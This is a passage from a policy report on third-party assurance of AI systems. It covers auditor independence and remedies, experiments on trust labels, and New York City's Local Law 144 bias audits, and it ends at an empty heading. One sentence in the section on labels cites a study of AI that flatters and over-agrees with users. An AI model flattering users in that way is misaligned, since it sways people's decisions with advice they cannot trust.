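GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found the errors in the EY and KPMG reports. It stood to gain from the publicity, but the Financial Times verified the KPMG errors.

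None of the four documents was an assurance report. Deloitte's were advice to governments, and EY's and KPMG's were general reports on business topics. Formal assurance has its own review procedures. Four cases are also too few to establish an error rate for firms that produce thousands of documents.

The cases are still relevant to competence. KPMG told The Next Web, for *KPMG pulled its AI report*, that it expects people to validate AI content and check its sources. It therefore had a stated control that apparently failed in practice, which is the kind of failure it offers to find for clients. Outsiders caught these errors because the reports were public, and they would find it much harder to catch an invented source in an assurer's confidential working papers.

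### Are some reports rubber stamps?

Delve sells software that helps companies gather evidence for SOC 2 security reports and for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company told a reporter in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers. In March, an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), accused the company in *Delve* of producing fake evidence, drafting auditors' conclusions and sending clients to firms that simply approved them.

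Delve denies this. It says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their own opinions, and that the allegedly fake evidence was standard templates (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). If the accusations are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing, and IANS Research warns that those companies may bear the liability.

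The AICPA provides better evidence of a wider problem, since it has an interest in protecting SOC 2's reputation. Its vice president for ethics, Carl Mayes, said in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms rely "too heavily" on outside SOC platforms. One sign is identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. The AICPA has told peer reviewers, who check accounting firms' work, to treat such engagements as failing professional standards. If reviewers see warning signs, they may compare about five engagements.

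Auditors can come under pressure from a software vendor as well as from the client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) describes arrangements in which the vendor sends the auditor most of its clients, sets the audit fee or deadline, or charges the auditor for access to evidence. It also warns against advertising a "100% pass rate". The article covers security rather than AI, but the AICPA is now adding AI to SOC 2, and the same firms will be able to sell the new version.

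### What auditors said in 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit, and interviewed ten leading figures. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the organisation didn't make. One ignored recommendation was enough to count, so this result may make the problem look worse than it is. It is more telling that 28 of 43 respondents needed but lacked a commitment from the organisation to fix problems within a set time.

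Most respondents wanted laws requiring at least partial publication of audit results, but when 43 auditors were asked for examples, only four linked to any results. Several cited confidentiality agreements. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, said she couldn't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". Yet when respondents named the best auditors, they tended to choose people who published their work. Publishing may help an auditor's reputation but also drive away clients.

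Parts of the survey are now out of date. An internal auditor at a social media company told the researchers that there were "literally no standards", and only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and tools. Today an assurer can work to ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, and certifiers have rules on training and impartiality. These changes should make auditors more competent and their work more consistent. But they don't require a client to publish a bad result or fix the agent, and the client usually still pays the assurer.

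### Who else could choose or pay?

| Remedy | What it could improve | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Competence | Fees and assessments, which small auditors may struggle to afford | The client still chooses and pays |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Readers' ability to discount a report | Some paperwork for each audit | The assurer's incentives |
| Pooled or public funding | Freedom from any single client | A levy or taxes, and a body to run the fund | Pressure from large contributors or politicians |
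| Random assignment | Opinion-shopping | Time for each new assurer to learn the system | The client's control of access |
| A clearinghouse | Competence, funding and choice together | Legislation, industry fees and a new federal body | Companies that stay out |
| Insurers | The reward for being accurate | Examinations, paid for through premiums | Harm that leads to no claim |

Accreditation already exists in Singapore, where AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* assesses companies that test generative AI and introduces them to customers. In the 2022 survey, though, 75 respondents ranked accreditation of auditors last among their regulatory priorities. Critics feared it could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. A law could avoid excluding these groups by requiring accreditation only for formal assurance.

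Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, and firms could start immediately. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist that covers how the organisers selected the auditors, whether the company had paid them before and what the company kept off limits. The bank would want to know that the assurer also earned £100,000 from advising the supplier, but it would have little to guide it in deciding how far to discount the report.

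Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled industry fund run by an independent non-profit, with criteria for who may assess and how. No company could then punish an assessor by withholding its fee. But the industry would help write the criteria, so companies could still jointly push for easier tests.

Random assignment would stop a supplier from picking a lenient assurer. Since the 1990s, South Korea's financial regulator has been able to assign auditors to companies it considers problematic, according to The CPA Journal's *The PCAOB as Third-Party Payer* (2019). Pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, reported more truthfully in a trial that combined assignment with central payment and spot checks. If a second assurer repeated one examination in ten at the full £40,000, spot checks would add only £4,000 to the average cost. The American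 audit profession has resisted Turner's plan to change who pays. In Thomson Reuters' *Saying Audit Quality is Stronger than Ever*, the profession's representative argued that Congress knew about the conflict of interest in the 1930s and required audits anyway, so reformers should weigh the costs of changing the system.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, offers the most complete plan. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them through industry fees, and assign them to audits. The government would directly oversee the auditing firms. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, and new auditors could get work without having to seek it from developers.

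The plan's main weakness is that its fee structure is opt-in. Careful developers gain most from joining, while those with something to hide may prefer to stay out, so the clearinghouse might mostly examine the companies that need it least. Large buyers could change that by refusing to deal with developers outside the scheme. The paper also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence, and gives this as a reason to use private auditors. But a politicised clearinghouse could still favour some auditors.

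The value of a rigorous examination to an insurer depends on how often defects lead to claims. Suppose a fifth of agents have a serious defect, a defective agent has a 30% chance of causing a claim, and a claim costs £1 million. An insurer that covers agents without examining them pays an average of £60,000 per agent in claims. If it refuses cover until the supplier repairs any defects found, a £40,000 examination that catches 90% of defects saves it an average of £54,000 in claims, while a lax examination that catches 30% saves only £18,000.

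If most of the harm falls on people who never claim, so that the chance of a claim is only 5%, the thorough examination saves the insurer just £9,000. The insurer would do better to skip it and charge a slightly higher premium. Insurers are therefore likely to be good judges of refund errors and data leaks, which lead to claims, and worse judges of unfair treatment that customers don't notice.

The bank could also hire the assurer directly, which the IAASB's standard allows. Ten banks sharing a £40,000 examination would pay £4,000 each, and the assurer would have good reason to tell them about the Polish problem. The supplier would have to give a firm it didn't choose access to its systems, and it is more likely to agree if the ten banks make that a condition of buying.

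## Do certificates and assurance reports make people trust AI more, and rightly?

If ten banks pay for an examination of the agent, somebody at each bank will probably read the report. The banks' customers will at most see a badge beside the chat window. Researchers have mostly studied people in the customers' position, by showing them a label and asking how much they trust the labelled system.

### Labels on imaginary systems

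In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each chose two imaginary uses of AI, one with high stakes (a medical diagnosis, a job application or a loan) and one with low stakes (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate for digital services, and asked participants to rate their trust again, assuming both systems had earned the label.

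Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use them rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively. Even with the label, people trusted the high-stakes systems less than they had trusted the low-stakes ones without it. Scharowski and colleagues report small to medium standardised effects of 0.27 to 0.51, calculated by dividing the average change by the spread of individual changes. Dividing the gain in high-stakes trust by the spread of the original ratings instead gives only about 0.3, which is easier to compare with results from experiments on separate groups.

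These participants rated the same systems twice, with an introduction to the label in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in three experiments by randomly choosing who saw a label. The largest had 846 participants, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Those who saw the label rated a fictional system's competence at 5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.27 among those who didn't, and their intention to use it at 4.04, compared with 3.40. The label had about the same effect for hiring software and music recommendations.

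In an earlier experiment with 232 people recruited through social media and direct messages, the same label raised the competence score by 2.63 points, more than three times as much as in the UK sample. Participants also read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. A bank customer who glances at a badge doesn't get this explanation, so the effect in practice could be smaller still.

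The label also made an unlabelled competitor seem less competent. People who had first seen a labelled system rated a second, unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label on the first. A supplier might therefore buy a certificate mainly because its rivals have one.

Other researchers found almost no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest some of it. One group got an automated adviser called FinBot, with no information about its quality. A second group read that TÜV, a German inspection body known for checking cars, had certified FinBot. A third read that a computer-checked mathematical proof had shown that FinBot worked correctly. A fourth group got a human adviser.

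Average trust in FinBot was 3.16 out of 5 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. These groups handed over an average of €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000 respectively, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The human adviser received an average of €59,700. Individual amounts varied so widely that, with about 130 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The results are compatible with the certificate having raised investment by as much as €10,000.

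One sentence in the description may explain why the certificate had so little effect. Participants read that the certificate showed FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. De Almeida and colleagues gave no such warning. Tausch and colleagues didn't show any group the certificate without that sentence, so we can't tell whether it made the difference.

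Who issues the label may also matter. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally left trust in an AI system unchanged, but that trust rose among people who trusted the issuing institution. The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify, a condition few commissioned audits could meet. But *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found mixed preferences between third-party certification and companies certifying themselves.

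### Would people act on it?

In the Swiss survey, 81% of participants said they would prefer an AI system with a label. Tausch and colleagues cite a similar result from finance, where about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when looking for an adviser. Yet in their own experiment, which used imaginary money, a certificate barely changed how much people invested.

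Ratings can also change without much change in behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on AI that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. Two of the three warnings lowered trust in the AI by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they had limited effect on how far its advice swayed people. People may respond differently to certificates than to warnings, but the result is a reason for caution about any label study that relies only on a questionnaire.

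Experience seems to affect trust more than either the certificate or the proof. Tausch and colleagues told half their participants that the adviser had earned 10% a year over five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year, and this news had a much larger effect. The bank's customers will probably judge the agent similarly, by whether it solved their last problem. But they may not notice a misfiled fraud report until the money has gone, so a good assurance report could tell them something that experience doesn't.

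Evidence from real markets suggests that seals can be worth money. Edelman points out that hundreds of websites renewed their TRUSTe privacy seals year after year, and that they could easily have tested whether the seals increased sales. He also cites research showing that merchants with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. The bank could run a similar test by showing the agent's badge to a random half of its customers and comparing how many in each half let the agent handle their problem. This would cost little and avoid the main weakness of the imaginary scenarios.

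### Lenders, investors and directors

The best evidence that outside checks change real decisions comes from audits of company accounts. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) studied privately held American firms, which aren't legally required to have their accounts audited. Firms with audits paid significantly lower interest, and lenders gave audited figures more weight when setting rates. The lenders had good reason to, because audited accounts were better at predicting a firm's future cash flows.

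Cassar's *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* gives the discount in a 2010 version of the study as 69 basis points, or 0.69 percentage points. At that rate, the software company would save £6,900 a year on a £1 million loan. It would have to borrow about £5.8 million for the lower interest to cover the cost of a £40,000 audit.

Firms that choose an audit may be safer borrowers anyway. Minnis dealt with this by modelling the choice together with the interest rate, to estimate what audited firms would have paid without an audit. That estimate depends partly on assumptions about why firms choose one. By contrast, Kosi, Sitar Šuštar and Valentinčič (2026), in *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*, found that voluntary audits led to higher interest rates among 7,420 small private firms between 2006 and 2022. Some of these firms bought audits because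 they exported or had complicated ownership, but others bought them because weak finances limited how much they could borrow. A lender could reasonably take an audit bought for the latter reason as a sign of trouble. A bank might have the same suspicion about a supplier that suddenly orders an assurance report on its AI agent.

Neither result necessarily applies to AI. Lenders read accounts as part of their job, and when a borrower defaults they can check whether the accounts were reliable. They can also compare firms' profits, because accounts follow common rules. A bank that buys an AI agent often has no common criteria for comparing it with others and no reliable way to discover its mistakes. A report on the agent may also go out of date much sooner than a firm's accounts.

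Cassar notes that lenders to private firms have other sources of information, which may limit what auditors can add. A buyer of AI whose only information comes from the supplier might value an outside check more than these lenders do.

Accounting researchers have also tested how investors respond to assurance over cybersecurity and social responsibility. In some of these experiments, investors were more willing to put money into a company when an outsider had verified its good record. There seems to be no comparable experiment yet on assurance over AI, with either investors or directors.

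In *Does financial disclosure and assurance (really) matter to equity crowdfunding investors?*, Aland, Cade and Donovan recruited people who had invested in young companies through crowdfunding and had them choose repeatedly between two offers that differed in eight respects. This design lets researchers compare what investors say matters to them with what drives their choices. It would also suit a study of AI assurance, with an assurance report as one of the features that vary.

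Customers are therefore the only one of the four audiences whose response to AI assurance has been studied much, and nearly all of those studies asked consumers to imagine a product. The experiments didn't include employees, directors or buyers like the bank's purchasing team, which could read a whole report and negotiate over it. The available evidence about investors and lenders concerns other kinds of assurance.

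### Is the trust deserved?

People will rely on a label even if no assessment supports it. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label. Green, yellow and red meant that a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI to a high, intermediate or low degree, respectively. Participants trusted green products most and would pay more for a product with a better rating.

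Pfeuffer concludes that such labels help people adjust their trust to the product. But the products didn't exist, so she assigned the colours at random rather than by any thresholds. The experiment shows that people understood and believed the colours, and they would presumably have believed wrong ones just as readily.

Products without a label got about the same ratings as those with a yellow label. If labelling is voluntary, a supplier whose agent would earn a red label therefore does better without one. That would keep weak suppliers out of a strict scheme, but a lax scheme attracts them, which is how Edelman explains the poor record of websites with TRUSTe's seal.

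In his account, reputable companies founded TRUSTe, partly because they preferred private certification to government regulation, so users had some reason to trust its first members. But TRUSTe depended on fees from the sites it certified, and stricter rules would have driven some of them away. Several of its rules repeated existing requirements. For example, US law already required companies to let people unsubscribe from marketing emails, and the credit card networks already required encryption.

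Suppose the seal costs £2,000 a year. A famous shop that visitors already trust might earn only £1,000 more by displaying it, while an obscure site that profits from its users' email addresses might earn £10,000 more. If both can pass, the obscure site has more reason to apply. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a test email address given to it received 485 emails in a week.

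Dubious members were also unlikely to lose their certification. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can stay profitable if either of two groups of users is large enough: those who learn slowly and still judge the seal by its earlier, better members, and those who never learn. If all users noticed and ignored the seal, nobody would pay for it.

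His account predicts that the quality of certified companies starts high and then declines. AI certification is young, so a good record among its early clients would be little guarantee of the quality of later ones. AIUC tests an agent by attacking it repeatedly, which should at least be harder for a weak supplier to pass than TRUSTe's self-assessments were.

### Can an audit make a harmful system look legitimate?

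In 2004, after complaints from users, TRUSTe investigated a company called Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. According to Edelman, later litigation by New York's attorney general revealed that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, in violation of its own privacy policy. A clean result can therefore do harm by giving a company an answer to its critics, as well as by misleading customers.

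ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* applies this objection to AI. A company that hires a respected auditor gains evidence of care to show a court, reassurance for its staff and some protection from further scrutiny, even if it fixes nothing. Regulators may decide because of the report that they needn't investigate, and people the system has harmed may then find it harder to get a hearing. The post is an opinion piece and doesn't measure whether scrutiny falls after an audit, but the incentives it describes are plausible.

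The post also argues that auditors can choose a measure of fairness that the client will pass. Suppose the bank's agent could freeze accounts when it suspects fraud, and that 200 of 1,000 older customers and 100 of 1,000 younger ones are victims of fraud. In both groups the agent catches 80% of the frauds, and 80% of its freezes are correct, so it treats the groups equally on these two measures.

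| | Older customers | Younger customers |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of fraud | 200 | 100 |
| Correct freezes | 160 | 80 |
| Mistaken freezes | 40 | 20 |
| Customers with no fraud | 800 | 900 |
| Share of those whose accounts it freezes by mistake | 5% | 2.2% |

An older customer with no fraud is more than twice as likely to lose access to their money by mistake. If *p* is the share of customers who are victims, *c* the share of frauds that the agent catches and *v* the share of its freezes that are correct, the rate of mistaken freezes is

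*c* × [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*].

When *p* differs between the groups, an imperfect agent that catches some fraud can't have equal results for the groups on all three measures. An auditor could choose the first two measures in good faith and issue an accurate report that omits the difference on the third, even though a reader may care about that one.

Assurance reports already describe their scope and limits at some length, which is the usual answer to the concern that readers will take them for general approval. A label has much less room for this, and people often misread labels. Scharowski and colleagues asked 12 people whether the four parts of the Swiss label meant what they had expected. Eleven said yes for security, but only two did for "fair user interaction", which covers matters such as equal treatment and price discrimination. Some worried that a label without accuracy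 figures could lead to "blind trust". In the larger survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, even though average trust had risen.

People may also assume that a seal covers things nobody checked. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it also raised shoppers' expectations of the products. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants wanted mathematical verification the most, although they understood seals for it the least.

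More detail doesn't always make readers more careful. When de Almeida and colleagues added the names of seven requirements to their label, trust rose further, although participants had no more evidence that the system met them. In the FinBot experiment, people who read about the mathematical proof rated their understanding of the adviser higher than did people who read nothing about its quality. The questionnaire didn't test their actual understanding, so some of that confidence may have been misplaced.

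A stated limit might work better if it described a failure that readers could act on. The badge beside the bank's chat window could state that the agent missed 27 of 600 test fraud reports written in Polish, and give a phone number for Polish speakers. Researchers could test whether this helps by showing people a good or bad agent, with or without the sentence, and counting how many Polish speakers phone the bank.

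## Did New York City's compulsory bias audits change hiring?

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain AI tools to choose staff must hire an independent auditor and publish how applicants of each sex and race fare. Nobody seems to have measured whether the law changed who gets hired. Researchers have found that few employers published an audit, and that the published audits could miss serious discrimination.

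### What does the law require?

Suppose the bank opens an office in New York and buys software that scores job applicants. The city's law bars employers from using such a tool without a bias audit less than a year old, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. The law covers promotion as well as hiring. It applies to employers of any size, but only for jobs located in the city, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

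Whether the bank needs an audit depends largely on how it uses the score. The law applies to software that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which DCWP limits to cases where the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the bank's recruiters gave an interview 40% of the weight, a written test 30% and the score 30%, the bank wouldn't need an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers can use the same software and only one of them may need to have it audited.

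The auditor must not have a financial stake in the employer or the tool, though the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

No tool can fail the audit, because the law sets no minimum result. The bank could publish very poor results and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. Publishing the results was meant to let applicants avoid employers with biased tools, which would lead employers to demand fairer ones from the companies that sell them.

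### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool passes. The impact ratio is then

group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group.

If the software passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The threshold is a rule of thumb, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that an employer broke or obeyed the law.

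When a tool gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits and has to use the measure they criticise. Suppose the bank's software scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But if the bank interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of those are men, it interviews women at a quarter of the rate for men, a ratio of 0.25.

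The law also lets auditors pool different jobs. Take two jobs with 100 male and 100 female applicants each:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 for women |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 for men |
| Both jobs pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled figures show no difference between men and women, even though each job is well below the four-fifths threshold and a woman who applies for job A is less likely to be selected than a man.

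Pooling has a legitimate use when an employer has few applicants. If only ten men and ten women apply for a job and the tool passes five men and three women, the ratio is also 0.6, but this could easily be chance. The law lets an auditor get a larger sample by combining data from several employers that use the same tool. The bank could therefore post an audit that contains almost no information about its own applicants.

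### What pooling hid in 4 million applications

The best evidence that this happens with real tools comes from Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability, and a model then recommends them or doesn't.

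Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the white rate is therefore 0.90, which is above 0.8. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 and unlikely to be due to chance. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and about 15% of applications.

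If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group for those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. This shortfall occurred even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. In HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana explains that a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, so that "the averages would look balanced".

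The study doesn't test Local Law 144, because its records run from December 2018 to December 2022, before enforcement began, and come from many countries. Fewer than half of the applicants stated their race. A low ratio can have a lawful explanation, and the researchers couldn't check how well the games predict performance at work. But the study does show that one vendor's pooled figures could look acceptable when the figures for many individual positions didn't. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report each position separately, and they note that the city's example of the calculation appears to merge all the data.

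### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for stronger rules, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

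In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues, who had studied 13 different reports a year earlier, found nine such ratios out of 386 (2.3%). Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts ratios. One audit can contain 23 ratios, with two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of one another, about 41% of audits with 23 ratios would include at least one.

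The audits often found possible problems, but many had large gaps in their demographic data. Of the 116 audits, 83% reported that some applicants' race or sex was unknown. *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance* (Ogbanufe, 2026) found that the share of applicants with missing information ranged from under 3% to over 50% across audit reports.

A small example shows how much this can matter. The software passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, it passed only 45 of 150 women, and their ratio falls to 0.6. If it passed all 50, the women's rate rises to 63%, and it is now the men whose ratio is below 0.8. In general, if a tool passes *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants of unknown background all belong to that group, its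 true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%, which is still large for audits that readers may find reassuring.

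Ogbanufe sees the gaps as a sign of "symbolic compliance", in which organisations follow a rule mainly for appearances. That may be true of some employers, but applicants can have good reasons not to tell an employer their race. Auditors are not allowed to fill the gaps by guessing, but *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that some do, for example by inferring race from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

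Other audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The law permits this when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could not show anything about how the tool treats people.

Even complete data might describe only one step in hiring. Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on their experience at Eticas, which sells software for these audits. They complain that a model's scores show who ranked highly but not who got an offer. They also note that the law doesn't specify how old the data may be or whether it has to come from New York.

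### Why a missing audit need not be a breach

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as if they were looking for work. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University's graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer but didn't find many more audits. They found audits from only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

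It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. But Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why they might not have found an audit or a notice:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided to keep the results private.
- It sends notices to applicants by email or post.
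- It has published the documents somewhere that is hard to find.

An employer that posts no audit may or may not be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. DCWP keeps no public register of audits or of employers that use the tools, so nobody could check their answers against one.

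An employer may even save money by keeping a bad result private. The maximum fine for breaking the law once a day for a year is $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants sue for much more. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Some thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below the four-fifths threshold. If they are right, the published audits overrepresent good results and make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

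### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people working with the law between July and December 2023, most of them from firms that audit or advise employers. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked particularly well. One described it as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better.

The auditors' main practical problem was getting data. The law places duties on the employer, but the company that sells the tool usually holds the records and may refuse to share them. Auditors who did get data had a lot of freedom in choosing what to use. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

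They also disagreed about what an independent auditor was. Some refused to give clients any advice, while others helped them prepare for the audit or fix problems afterwards, and a few employers had another of their own departments do the audit. Two interviewees said that wider services, such as help with data governance, paid better than helping with the audit alone. The interviewees would all gain from a law that covered more employers, so their complaints about its scope deserve slightly less weight. Their complaints about access to data are more convincing, because in making them they in effect admit that their own audits may be weak.

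### Did the city enforce it?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and cited poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers.

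RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches in the same group. A technology vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, adds that DCWP received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls, only three reached the right place.

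If DCWP notices one breach in 17, an employer that ignores the law for a year has an expected fine of about $32,000, assuming DCWP reviews every employer and fines at the maximum daily rate. The true figure is surely lower, because DCWP relies on complaints and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists.

DCWP promised improvements, and its enforcement has since become more aggressive in general. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay and a judgment with over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency over illegal fees. Neither case involved a hiring algorithm. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote in 2025, and the city doesn't seem to have announced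 a fine for a missing bias audit since then.

The law itself also appears unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's page on the law, showed no amendment, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the same duties under a heading about "enforcement gaps".

### Narrow scope, weak enforcement or auditing itself?

Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed blamed the definition of a covered tool, which the city narrowed after lobbying by vendors and large employers. The 23 employers that said the law didn't apply to them fit this explanation. But scope doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because some employers that accepted they were covered also appear to have broken the rules. Only 11 of the 391 employers had posted both an audit and a proper notice. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match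 only 13 of them with a report from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while the tool is in use. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, but probably not enough to account for all 12 unmatched reports.

Weak enforcement explains those lapses better. The two problems also make each other worse, because an inspector who finds no audit has to establish how much weight recruiters give a score before calling the missing audit a breach. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could check more easily whether a system does that.

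More inspectors and a wider definition would produce more audits but might not improve them. Employers could still publish pooled figures with half the applicants missing, and the law would not require them to act on a ratio of 0.6. Of the five links between an audit and less harm, the law requires an auditor to look for a problem and an employer to report it, and leaves the rest to applicants. But the students struggled to find the reports even with training, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

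The results of Local Law 144 are weak evidence about auditing in general, because the law requires little more than a set of ratios calculated from data that the client or vendor supplies. That is modest work by the standards of an assurance engagement. Lam and colleagues adapted their criterion audit to the law by adding checks on governance and risk, but employers don't have to buy this fuller version. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems, to deter clients from supplying false data. Nobody has compared how applicants are treated under thorough and minimal audits, so the case for better audits here is based on reasoning, without measured outcomes to support it.

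Still, some of these problems would remain under a stricter law, because employers would have the same reasons to hide bad results and vendors the same reasons to withhold data. A public register and a duty to repair or withdraw tools with unjustified disparities would help with hidden results. Legal duties on vendors would help with withheld data, but the city has limited power over vendors because many have no base there.

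### Did hiring change?

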